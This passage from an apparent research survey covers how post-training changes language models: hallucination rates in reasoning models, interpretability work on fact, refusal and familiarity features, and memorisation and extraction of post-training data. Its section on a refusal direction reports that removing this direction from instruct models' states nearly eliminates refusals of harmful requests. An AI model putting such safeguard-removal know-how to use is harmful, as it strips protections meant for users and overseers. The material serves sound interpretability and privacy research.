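On this reading, for every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI likewise attributes the result to o3 making more claims overall, and says the cause needs more research. The hallucination rates were closer on SimpleQA, at 51% for o3 and 44% for o1.

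o1 had also learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, so these figures do not compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one. Outsiders cannot examine the PersonQA questions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test, and doubted that the result deserved so many headlines.

Some later models hallucinate much less. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports a SimpleQA hallucination rate of about 26% for OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, against about 75% for o4-mini. In OpenAI's system card, o4-mini answered only 20% of SimpleQA correctly. Its successor is also small and is unlikely to have known most of the other answers, so it probably declined to answer far more often. GPT-6 Astra also guessed less in 2026 because it abstained more, though GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses often.

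Studies comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones disagree. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models across six pairs and three benchmarks, including for DeepSeek-R1 compared with V3. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that R1 beat V3 by 28.5% to 23.8% on SimpleQA and by 79.0% to 76.8% on TriviaQA. Both results can be true, because a model can recall more obscure facts than its predecessor and still do worse on Li and Ng's benchmarks. Two of these count untruthful answers to questions, and in the third, the model chooses which of two given answers is correct.

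Yao and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in training. All four reasoning models trained with SFT on long reasoning and then reinforcement learning gained accuracy on both benchmarks. Models trained without the SFT stage mostly lost accuracy. One of them, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, scored 15.5% on TriviaQA, while its base model scored 45.4%. Models trained only to imitate a stronger model's reasoning also lost accuracy on average, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

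The choice of baseline may account for some of this pattern. Yao and colleagues compared three of the four successful models with ordinary chat versions, and all the others with base models given three solved examples. Base models often recall more than their instruct versions, so they are harder to beat. The lost points also don't all reflect lost facts, because models from the weaker groups more often got stuck repeating the same flawed line of thought, and those trained without SFT sometimes gave a final answer that contradicted their own reasoning.

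Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a version of Qwen2.5 32B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On medical codes with the explanation prompt, it scored 38.0%, compared with 47.5% for the instruct version and 51.3% for the reasoning version. In 80% of the 40 wrong answers they examined, it wrote words such as "wait" but never really changed its first guess. Four of Li and Ng's six pairs also involve imitation-trained models, so their results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

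Longer reasoning does not reliably help either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models at different reasoning lengths. The accuracy of o4-mini barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, and GPT-5 mini hallucinated more when it reasoned for longer. Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the lower limit had often cut their reasoning short. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes the effect of full training pipelines as unsettled.

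Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, the variance of a simple policy-gradient update, divided by the square of its mean, is roughly $(1-p)/p$. At $p=0.01$ this is 99, so learning is very noisy. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no reward, so training does not change its answer. These arguments explain why training may fail to correct errors, but they are less able to explain why it would create new ones.

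A more direct problem is that true and false reasoning earn the same reward when they lead to the same final answer. To address this, Li and Ng also check each sentence of the reasoning against a reference text, rewarding supported statements and penalising contradicted ones. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced hallucination and improved mathematical reasoning. The check works only for questions that come with a suitable reference text.

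## What post-training changes inside the network

Two models can hold the same facts and still give different answers, so researchers have also compared the internals of base and tuned models. These look much alike when the models handle short, familiar facts, but differ more clearly in how the models refuse.

Each layer of a model produces one internal state for every token, and the next layer computes new states from these. Researchers can read the states, compare them between models, or overwrite them to see how the answer changes.

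### Where a fact takes effect

Causal tracing corrupts an input so that the model fails to recall a fact. It then restores internal states one at a time from a run on the original input and records which restorations let the model recall the fact again.

Researchers have mapped where a fact takes effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using the base, SFT-only and instruct versions of each. They paired true and false statements that mostly differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Tokyo is in France". After four solved examples, the model judged a statement TRUE or FALSE. The researchers ran the false statement, replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from the true statement, and measured how far the verdict moved towards TRUE. They repeated this for every token and layer. Only the states at the tokens that carry the fact, and at the last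 token, had much influence.

For Mistral 7B, the base model's maps had these correlations with those of the tuned versions:

| Statements | Pairs | Base and instruct | Base and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 229 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| The same, negated | 218 | 0.988 | 0.968 |
| One number is larger than another | 389 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| One number is smaller than another | 249 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
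| Meanings of Spanish words | 11 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| The same, negated | 15 | 0.986 | −0.078 |
| Facts taken from instruction data | 37 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The one negative figure comes from a model that could not do the task. It gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements, so almost any replacement seemed to work. The Llama maps also agreed closely. The researchers conclude that post-training has little influence on where a model stores facts.

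However, an unchanged location does not prove that the content is the same. If restoring the state at the city's name raised the probability of TRUE by 0.8 in the base model and by 0.4 in the tuned one, and every other effect were also halved, the correlation between the maps would still be exactly 1. Most points on a map are also close to zero in both models, which helps keep the correlation high. The normalised maps for cities differed by as much as 0.4 at single points.

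The researchers also moved states between versions, and found that states from the base model worked in the tuned versions, while the reverse transfer was less successful. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and also develops new ones. The successful transfer shows that a tuned model can still use a fact in the form the base model gives it, but not that the tuned model would produce that state by itself.

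These tests are also poorly suited to finding the losses that appear in written answers. Many of the statements concern widely documented facts, two of the sets only compare numbers, and the model has to recognise a true statement instead of producing the answer. Losses like Gemma 3 27B's on the areas of lakes, or on facts that appear only a few times in the pretraining data, could leave all of these maps unchanged.

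Copying hidden states from the base version of Gemma 3 into the instruct version could help show where the instruct version loses factual recall. Researchers would choose lakes whose area only the base model gets right, then replace the instruct model's hidden state for the lake's name with the base model's. If the instruct model then gave the correct area, its later layers could still use the information, and the problem would be in how it represents the name. If it did not, the problem would more probably be in the later layers.

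### A direction for truth

A model's internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A state's position along any direction in this space is a single number. If the states a model produces for true statements lie further along some direction than those for false ones, they contain information about truth that is easy to read.

The researchers who made the maps looked for such an arrow by subtracting one average from another:

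$$t^{\,l}=\underset{\text{true}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;h^{\,l}-\underset{\text{false}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;h^{\,l}$$

Here $h^{\,l}$ is the state at layer $l$ for the last token of a statement. They computed the direction from five sets of statements and used it to classify a sixth, which tests whether it works beyond one subject. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test statements | Base direction, base model | Instruct direction, instruct model | Base direction, instruct model |
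|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's direction worked about as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own, and it worked better on three of the six sets. Adding or subtracting it also moved the instruct model's verdicts 66–90% of the way to the opposite answer, compared with 62–88% for the instruct model's own direction. Results for Mistral were similar.

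The base model's direction separated true from false statements about cities more accurately after tuning (95.9%) than before (81.1%). This fits the WikiMem result, in which instruction tuning helped models rank true values above false ones. However, accuracy on inventors and animals fell slightly.

### A direction for refusal

Applying the same subtraction to harmful and harmless requests, instead of true and false statements, gives a direction for refusal. Removing this direction from a model's states should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The researchers tested both changes on 100 requests of each kind and counted replies that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

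| Instruct model | Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 98% | 0% |
| | Its own | 1% | 100% |
| | Base model's | 95% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 98% | 2% |
| | Its own | 0% | 75% |
| | Base model's | 87% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | None | 85% | 3% |
| | Its own | 4% | 68% |
| | Base model's | 13% | 27% |

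In Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction had little effect on the instruct version, so post-training seems to have built a largely new mechanism for refusing. The researchers draw the same conclusion for Qwen, but their figures only partly support it. Removing the base model's direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the instruct model's own direction did.

The SFT version of Llama was another exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. The researchers suggest that DPO may later have reduced the instruct version's tendency to refuse. However, the SFT version came from a separate project with different data and was not an earlier checkpoint of the instruct version, so the difference cannot be attributed to DPO.

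### Confidence

Post-trained and base models often assign different probabilities to the same answer. One possible cause is a group of "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which have large output weights but hardly affect the ranking of possible next tokens. They work like a temperature setting, sharpening or flattening all the probabilities together.

The same team picked out ten such neurons in each version of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each model, eight to ten of the neurons were the same before and after post-training, with almost identical weights. The team concludes that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. But they examined only the neurons' output weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more strongly.

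### Questions and statements

Zhang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models recall more facts than instruct models, also compared the models' hidden states. They wrote each of 100 medical procedure codes as a question and as a statement. For code 87.15, the question was what the code's description is, and the statement was that it is "contrast radiogram of sinus". They then measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last token and that of the base model, Qwen2.5 32B, averaged over all layers. A similarity of 1 means that two states point in the same direction.

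| Version | Similarity to base, questions | Similarity to base, statements | Score on medical codes, direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 22.1% |
| Instruct | 0.966 | 0.976 | 37.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 | 48.2% |
| Trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 0.808 | 0.892 | 37.5% |

In all three tuned versions, internal representations of questions changed more from the base model than those of statements did. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training changes how a model processes questions but leaves its representations of facts intact.

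The average gap is only about 0.01 for the instruct and reasoning versions. It is wider in the final layer, where the instruct version's similarity falls to 0.729 for questions and 0.871 for statements. The final layer also determines the model's next word. At the end of a question, that word begins the answer, and post-training deliberately changes how answers begin. The gap may therefore reflect a change in reply style as much as a change in how the model retrieves the fact.

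The statements are weak evidence that the facts are intact, because each one contains the fact being tested. A model that had never learned code 87.15 could still process the words "contrast radiogram of sinus" much as the base model does. Zhang and colleagues could check this by pairing codes with the wrong descriptions. If the similarity were still about 0.97, it would be a poor measure of stored knowledge.

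The size of the change does not match the scores either. The imitation-trained version differs most from the base model, but with the direct prompt it scored almost the same as the instruct version. The base model's 22.1% is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test's format probably lowered its score.

### Features for familiar names

The refusal direction above concerns harmful requests. A model that declines to answer because it lacks knowledge needs some internal signal of whether it can recall facts about the subject. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a signal in Gemma 2, and it was already present in the base model.

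They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if every answer was wrong, and discarded the rest. They read the states with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, tends to become active on one kind of input.

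Ferrando and colleagues scored every feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. To find a feature that worked for all four types of name, they chose the one with the highest minimum score across the types. One resulting feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and its counterpart to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The best features were in the middle layers.

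Next, they changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, but led the model to invent details about a made-up player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

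The features came from a dictionary trained on the base model, yet they controlled refusals that Gemma's developers had taught the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused a mechanism built in pretraining. They pushed the hidden state by about twice its own length, so the results show what the feature can do more clearly than what it normally does. As a control, they pushed with random features at the same strength.

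The "unknown" feature also affects recall. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and some retrieve facts associated with a name. These fact-retrieving heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature reduced their attention even to known ones. If post-training strengthened this feature for moderately obscure names, a model could decline to answer more often and also retrieve stored facts less reliably. Ferrando and colleagues did not measure whether post-training does this.

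### The default refusal in Claude

Later work traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the prompt lacked the chat format. When asked the same thing in chat, it responded with an apology, writing that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which switch off the "can't answer" group and let the model reply. When researchers activated the "known answer" features for an unfamiliar name, Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

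Familiarity with a name can also switch off the refusal when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Claude refuse.

Some interventions failed, such as activating the "unknown name" features to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The successful ones had to be very strong, and the researchers concede that they have found only part of the mechanism. Both answers about Batkin also came from the same tuned weights, so the contrast between them shows the effect of the chat layout. The idea that fine-tuning created the default refusal is an inference from that contrast.

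### Tests from 2026

Other models seem to lean towards answering. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the answer. Just before the first word of the reply, they took the score of the most likely word that wouldn't begin an abstention and subtracted the score of the most likely word that would. A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

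On average, a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time. However, 27% of the unanswerable questions also had a positive margin.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block. They trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question, first while pushing every gate open and then while pushing every gate closed. The parts whose gates resisted the push mattered to the decision, and they made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Those in earlier layers mostly promoted answering. Those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the parts that promoted answering tenfold nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the parts that promoted abstaining a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers.

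This differs from Claude, where refusal is the default and recognising a name has to switch it off. The difference could come from post-training or from the questions used, since a familiar name does not make an unanswerable question answerable. Nguyen and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show which of these parts existed before tuning.

Recognising a name and refusing to answer also appear to be separate steps. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction for familiarity in the middle layers of Gemma 4 12B. Pushing the model strongly towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse to answer about every well-known athlete, and pushing it the other way ended its refusals about unknown and invented athletes. A second direction, in later layers, suppressed refusals without changing familiarity. Without any push, the model refused to answer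 about seven well-known athletes, mostly those with lower familiarity.

A model's internal states can indicate that a name is unfamiliar without causing the model to refuse. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate famous from invented athletes almost perfectly using the internal states of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, even at 1.5 billion parameters. Yet the models wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes, and only the largest, with 11 billion parameters, ever refused, doing so twice. A developer could use the classifier to block such answers, but it scores obscure real people much like invented ones, so it would also block any accurate answers the model could give about them.

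## Memorisation of the data used in post-training

Post-training uses its own data, some of which is sensitive. Developers train on real conversations with users, answers written by contractors, and problem sets that they keep from competitors. Pappu and colleagues were the first to measure, stage by stage, how much of this data a model memorises. They trained Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to fill a gap in code using the code before and after it.

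The test data were 6,554 short Python programs on cryptographic tasks, written by a larger Gemini model. In 2,992 of them, one line opened a file. In about half of these, the researchers replaced the file path with one of 100 invented paths that resemble personal data, such as a folder belonging to "MeganCollins". Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs. In the programs that opened no file, the text to complete was a random line of code.

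### Why the test needs a control model

If a prompt ends with `range(10`, almost any competent model will add the closing bracket. The output matches the training example, but the match is no evidence of memory. Pappu and colleagues therefore measured counterfactual memorisation, which compares the model with a control model that never trained on the example. Write $x_p$ for the prompt, $x_t$ for the true continuation, $f_1$ for the model and $f_2$ for the control. The example counts as memorised if

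$$d\big(f_1(x_p),\,x_t\big)\le 0.1\quad\text{and}\quad d\big(f_2(x_p),\,x_t\big)>0.1$$

Here $d$ is the normalised edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A threshold of 0.1 allows up to five differences in a 50-character line. Both models complete `range(10` correctly, so the second condition fails and the example doesn't count. A path to MeganCollins's research folder counts if only $f_1$ produces it.

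In principle, every example needs its own control model, trained on everything except that example. Training that many models would take far too much compute, so the researchers used one control trained on none of the test programs. This may inflate the results, because several of the programs printed in the paper call the same library, `legitimate_crypto`. A model trained on thousands of such programs could learn how the library is typically used and guess a line it had never seen, while the control could not.

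### Results at each stage

The first experiment tested whether reinforcement learning removes what SFT has put in. After SFT on the test programs, the model had memorised 319 of roughly 3,500 random lines. Pappu and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on other data with three strengths of the KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point. In all three runs, 43–47% of the 319 lines stayed memorised. The file paths depended much more on the penalty:

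| Stage | KL coefficient | Completions with the personal-looking path |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | none | 54.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 54.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 46.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.005 | 12.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, examples memorised in SFT mostly remain memorised after RLHF. This was true of the file paths under the two stronger penalties, but the model stopped reproducing more than half of the lines of code. The paths may have lasted better because each appeared in about 15 programs.

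The test also used only greedy completions. A line the model no longer produces may still be its second most likely completion, so these figures don't show that reinforcement learning erased anything. The researchers also didn't test training without the KL penalty, which many recent recipes omit.

The other experiments used the same programs at different stages, starting from models that had not been fine-tuned on them.

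| How the model used the programs | Lines of code memorised | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model, then reinforcement learning, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training with IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference training with IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

In the second row, reinforcement learning used the prompts from these programs, but only the reward model trained on the answers. A separate test checked whether the model had memorised the prompts by giving it 50 tokens of a prompt and checking the next 50. After 70 passes through the data with the weakest penalty, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. A tenfold higher learning rate nearly doubled the memorised share in a shorter run. The share stayed below 1% with the larger Gemini Pro and with other datasets, including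 the LIMA prompts.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference training for sensitive data, but their comparison is indirect because the runs with IPO, the direct preference method, used Gemma and the others used Gemini. The controls also differed, since the Gemini control had already been trained to complete code and the Gemma control was the base model. If base Gemma was worse than the Gemini control at filling gaps in code, it would have failed on easy lines too, and more of the trained model's good guesses would have counted as memorised.

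The file paths complicate the conclusion further, because IPO led to hardly any memorisation of them, even though it led to about as much memorisation of random lines as SFT did. The paths were the most sensitive-looking data in the experiment, and on them IPO was much closer to RLHF than to SFT.

### Why a reward carries little text

The large gap between SFT and RLHF on the same Gemini model has a simple explanation in what each method does to the weights. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, set the two updates side by side. Leaving out the KL term and the averaging over tokens, they are

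$$\text{SFT:}\;\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{data}}\mid x)\qquad\qquad\text{RL:}\;\;A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\quad y\sim\pi_\theta$$

Here $y_{\text{data}}$ is the answer in the dataset, $y$ is an answer the model generates, and the advantage $A(y)$ is a single number for the whole of $y$. Suppose the model gives a particular file path a probability of one in a billion. SFT can raise that probability at the first step. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce the exact path until the model generates it, which will practically never happen. A reward model could at most guide the model there gradually, by scoring similar paths higher.

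IPO trains on the text in the dataset, as SFT does, but like DPO it can widen the gap in likelihood between a better and a worse answer without making the better one likely enough for the model to generate. This could be why the model reproduced so few of the file paths, though Pappu and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

There is some further theoretical support for treating direct preference training as the riskier method. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) derives upper bounds on how far DPO and PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, fall short of the best possible reward, and concludes that DPO overfits its preference data more. But a looser upper bound for DPO doesn't prove that it actually falls further short.

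General preferences do pass from the reward model to the language model. When Pappu and colleagues trained against their reward model with the weakest KL penalty, the language model came to answer every prompt with `#`, the sign that opens a comment in Python, without reproducing the text of any comments. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the test programs, and the reward model had learned to score all lines from those programs highly.

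The reward model itself does memorise its data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of two collections of human preferences, so that each pair of answers was in 20 subsets and absent from five. They measured counterfactual memorisation as the average probability of ranking a pair correctly after training on it, minus the average probability when the pair was held out.

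The most heavily memorised pairs often had one answer that the user strongly preferred, and a good reward model should rank such pairs correctly without having seen them. The reward models also learned to recognise which chatbot had written an answer, and memorised the cases in which a usually unpopular chatbot won. These scores measure rankings, so they don't show that anyone could recover the text of a conversation from a reward model. They do suggest that the reward model memorises private preference data more than the chatbot does, which matters if a developer releases both.

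### Near-copies and questions from reinforcement learning

Edit distance misses copies that change the details. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice arithmetic problem that OLMo 2 13B produced. The question and answer matched a problem in the training data, and the working was nearly the same, but the wrong options were different. By string matching, the two problems were 0.70 similar, well below the usual threshold of 0.9.

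Barbero and colleagues compared meanings instead. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector of length 1, and measured the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors are identical. They counted an output as memorised if its similarity to any training example was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading samples. The arithmetic question scored 0.986. They had OLMo 2 13B generate a million texts and searched the model's 939,000 SFT examples for the closest match to each. String matching had found almost no memorisation in a smaller sample, and they conservatively estimated that it missed at least nine-tenths of what the new measure found.

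But this measure has no control model, and a base model trained on many arithmetic quizzes might also produce something close to a training question. Barbero and colleagues found that SFT examples were more likely to reappear if similar ones were in the earlier training data, so some of the reproduced text may come as much from pretraining as from SFT. Their figures and those for Gemini Nano-1 also measure different things, since a near-copy of a quiz question doesn't reveal anyone's file path, though it could reveal a problem set that a company paid for.

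OLMo 2 7B did about as well on most benchmarks after SFT on roughly 930,000 generated examples as after SFT on the original data. It scored 24.9% on PopQA with the generated examples and 25.3% with the original data, but it did much worse at following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). This is stronger evidence that the generated examples are useful for training than that they were memorised, because new examples in the same style could teach the same skills.

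More surprisingly, Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The model, Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, is a version of Qwen2.5 7B whose developers trained it on mathematics with PPO and published the questions. In 100,000 texts that it generated, the reproduced questions were followed by the model's own reasoning and the right answer. Many training questions were also more probable after reinforcement learning than before, with some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

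The reward doesn't depend on repeating the question, and Barbero and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The model may have become more likely to write mathematics questions in general. Comparing the training questions with similar ones left out of training would test this. Some of the training questions may also have been in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. The result doesn't contradict the rate of under 0.5% for Gemini Nano-1, because Barbero and colleagues don't report what share of questions was reproduced, and a few hundred verbatim copies from a set of 142,770 would be well below 0.5%.

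Reinforcement learning also leaves detectable traces of its training data, even when the model doesn't reproduce any of it. Liu and colleagues tried to identify the prompts a model had trained on by comparing the model with its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. They measured how much more often it solved each problem and how much its answers had changed. A score based on these measures was higher for a training prompt than for an unused one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score worked less well on problems the model could already solve, from which a model learns little under GRPO.

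The probability a model assigns to a fixed text is a less reliable sign of what it trained on after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared problems a model had trained on with problems it had not. After SFT, the reference solutions to the training problems were easier to predict, both from the model's internal states and from its output, and the difference grew with each pass through the data. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model behaved differently on its training problems without a matching rise in the usual probability-based signals. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) gives the same explanation as Liu and colleagues, that the model trains on reasoning it wrote itself and so has no fixed text to fit. An auditor who checks only for memorised answers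 could therefore wrongly conclude that a developer had never used a set of problems.

### What SFT memorises

SFT carries the clearest risk of memorisation, but models don't memorise every part of an answer equally. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks and added examples to the training data whose answers contained an invented secret. In one task, the model classified customers' messages to a bank, and each planted answer included a customer's name and a four-digit reference code. In some runs the prompt also contained the code, and in others it had "[redacted]" in its place.

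Afterwards, they hid the code in every prompt and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code comes $r$-th, its exposure is

$$\log_2 10{,}000-\log_2 r$$

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29. A model that had not memorised the code would be about equally likely to rank it anywhere in the list, giving a median exposure of 1.

When the training prompts hid the code, GPT-OSS-20B reached a median exposure of 13.29 after 16 appearances. When the prompts showed the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. The model wrote the right code each time in training, but it was copying from the prompt. When the researchers put a different code there, it copied that one instead. Similarly, a vision-language model that read longer codes from screenshots reached maximum exposure after four appearances of a hidden code, but was still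 near chance after 128 appearances of a visible one.

This is probably because a model that can copy the code already predicts it almost perfectly, so the loss is small and training does little to link the code with the customer's name. The same should apply to facts. A training question that comes with the passage containing its answer probably adds less to a model's factual recall than one the model has to answer from its weights.

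The number of repetitions is therefore not enough to predict memorisation. For hidden codes, the results also depended on when the codes appeared in training and whether the learning rate changed. With a constant learning rate, GPT-OSS-20B had a median exposure of 3.68 for codes that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training, and 13.29 for codes that appeared eight times in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell towards zero over the run, the early codes had the higher median exposure (8.76, compared with 1.32 for the late codes), presumably because late examples then hardly changed the weights.

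Memorisation also depended on the other planted examples. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code appeared four times, but 13.29 when some of the others appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that an audit that finds little memorisation under one arrangement can't rule it out under another. The warning also applies to the Gemini experiments, which used 100 paths that each appeared about 15 times.

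Some of the risk of memorisation can be predicted before training starts. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models for one pass over a million short passages from each of several sources. They counted a passage as memorised if the fine-tuned model could complete it exactly and the base model could not. The share of passages that Pythia 1.4B memorised ranged from 0.015% for web pages to 4.6% for company emails. A classifier using only information from the base model could rank a memorised passage above an unmemorised one at least 90% of the time in every source. The strongest signals were how predictable the passage already was to the base model and how much a single training step on it lowered the loss.

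Passages that overlapped with Pythia's pretraining data were generally easier to learn. Among equally easy passages, the memorised ones usually shared far more of their wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical passages, the median count of repeated eight-token sequences was 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the others.

Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size also multiplied the memorisation rate by 2.5 to 6.8, depending on the data source. Borkar and colleagues trained on plain text and did not test instruction tuning, but one of their sources was WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Memorisation of WildChat was the hardest to predict.

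### Reducing memorisation in fine-tuning

The most direct remedy is to leave out the riskiest passages. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 10% of passages that their classifier ranked highest and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on the rest, memorisation fell from 0.86% to 0.01% for mathematical text, from 3.72% to 1.87% for code, and from 4.87% to 2.90% for WildChat. Removing a random 10% made little difference. Removing the highest-ranked passages lowered scores by no more than 1.7 points on any of five benchmarks.

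A developer who needs all the data can reduce memorisation by stopping training earlier. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples for as many as eight passes. They found that memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes, often before performance on the task peaked, so stopping at the best score is often too late to prevent it.

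They found that a model usually began to reproduce runs of four to six tokens from a passage before it could complete the passage exactly, so these short overlaps can be used as a warning sign. Stopping training when the average overlap reached 20% cut memorisation by more than half. A second method adds a penalty to the loss when the model becomes much more confident about such runs than the original model was.

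| Model | No protection | Early stopping | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% |

Averaged over six models, early stopping left task performance 7.8 points below the best score, and the penalty left it about 5 points below. The memorisation percentages are much higher than most that Borkar and colleagues found, partly because the models made several passes over few examples and had to reproduce only 20 tokens instead of 50. Any exact match counts as memorisation, so some matches may be stock phrases that the base model could already complete.

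The choice of which weights to train also greatly affects how much a model memorises. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia text with several methods, then tested whether the loss on a passage revealed that the model had trained on it. After five passes through the data, a training passage had a lower loss than an unseen one almost 100% of the time when all the weights were trained. With LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers, the figure was 79%. With prompt tuning, which freezes the network and trains only a few vectors placed before the input, it was 48%, no better than chance.

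Prompt tuning predicted new Wikipedia text slightly better than LoRA did, so its low score doesn't mean that it learned nothing. But it has very little room for memorising, because its eight vectors hold about 33,000 numbers in total, for more than 22,000 training passages. LoRA may protect less well in larger models. On the same text, it left no detectable trace in any of the five models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, where full training gave figures from 60% to almost 100%.

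## Text memorised in pretraining, before and after post-training

Post-training also affects how a model uses text it memorised in pretraining, even when the new training data contain none of that text. In one experiment, reinforcement learning on factual questions led models to give out more real email addresses. In another, models had almost lost their advantage on leaked test questions, and post-training revived it.

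### Email addresses from the Enron archive

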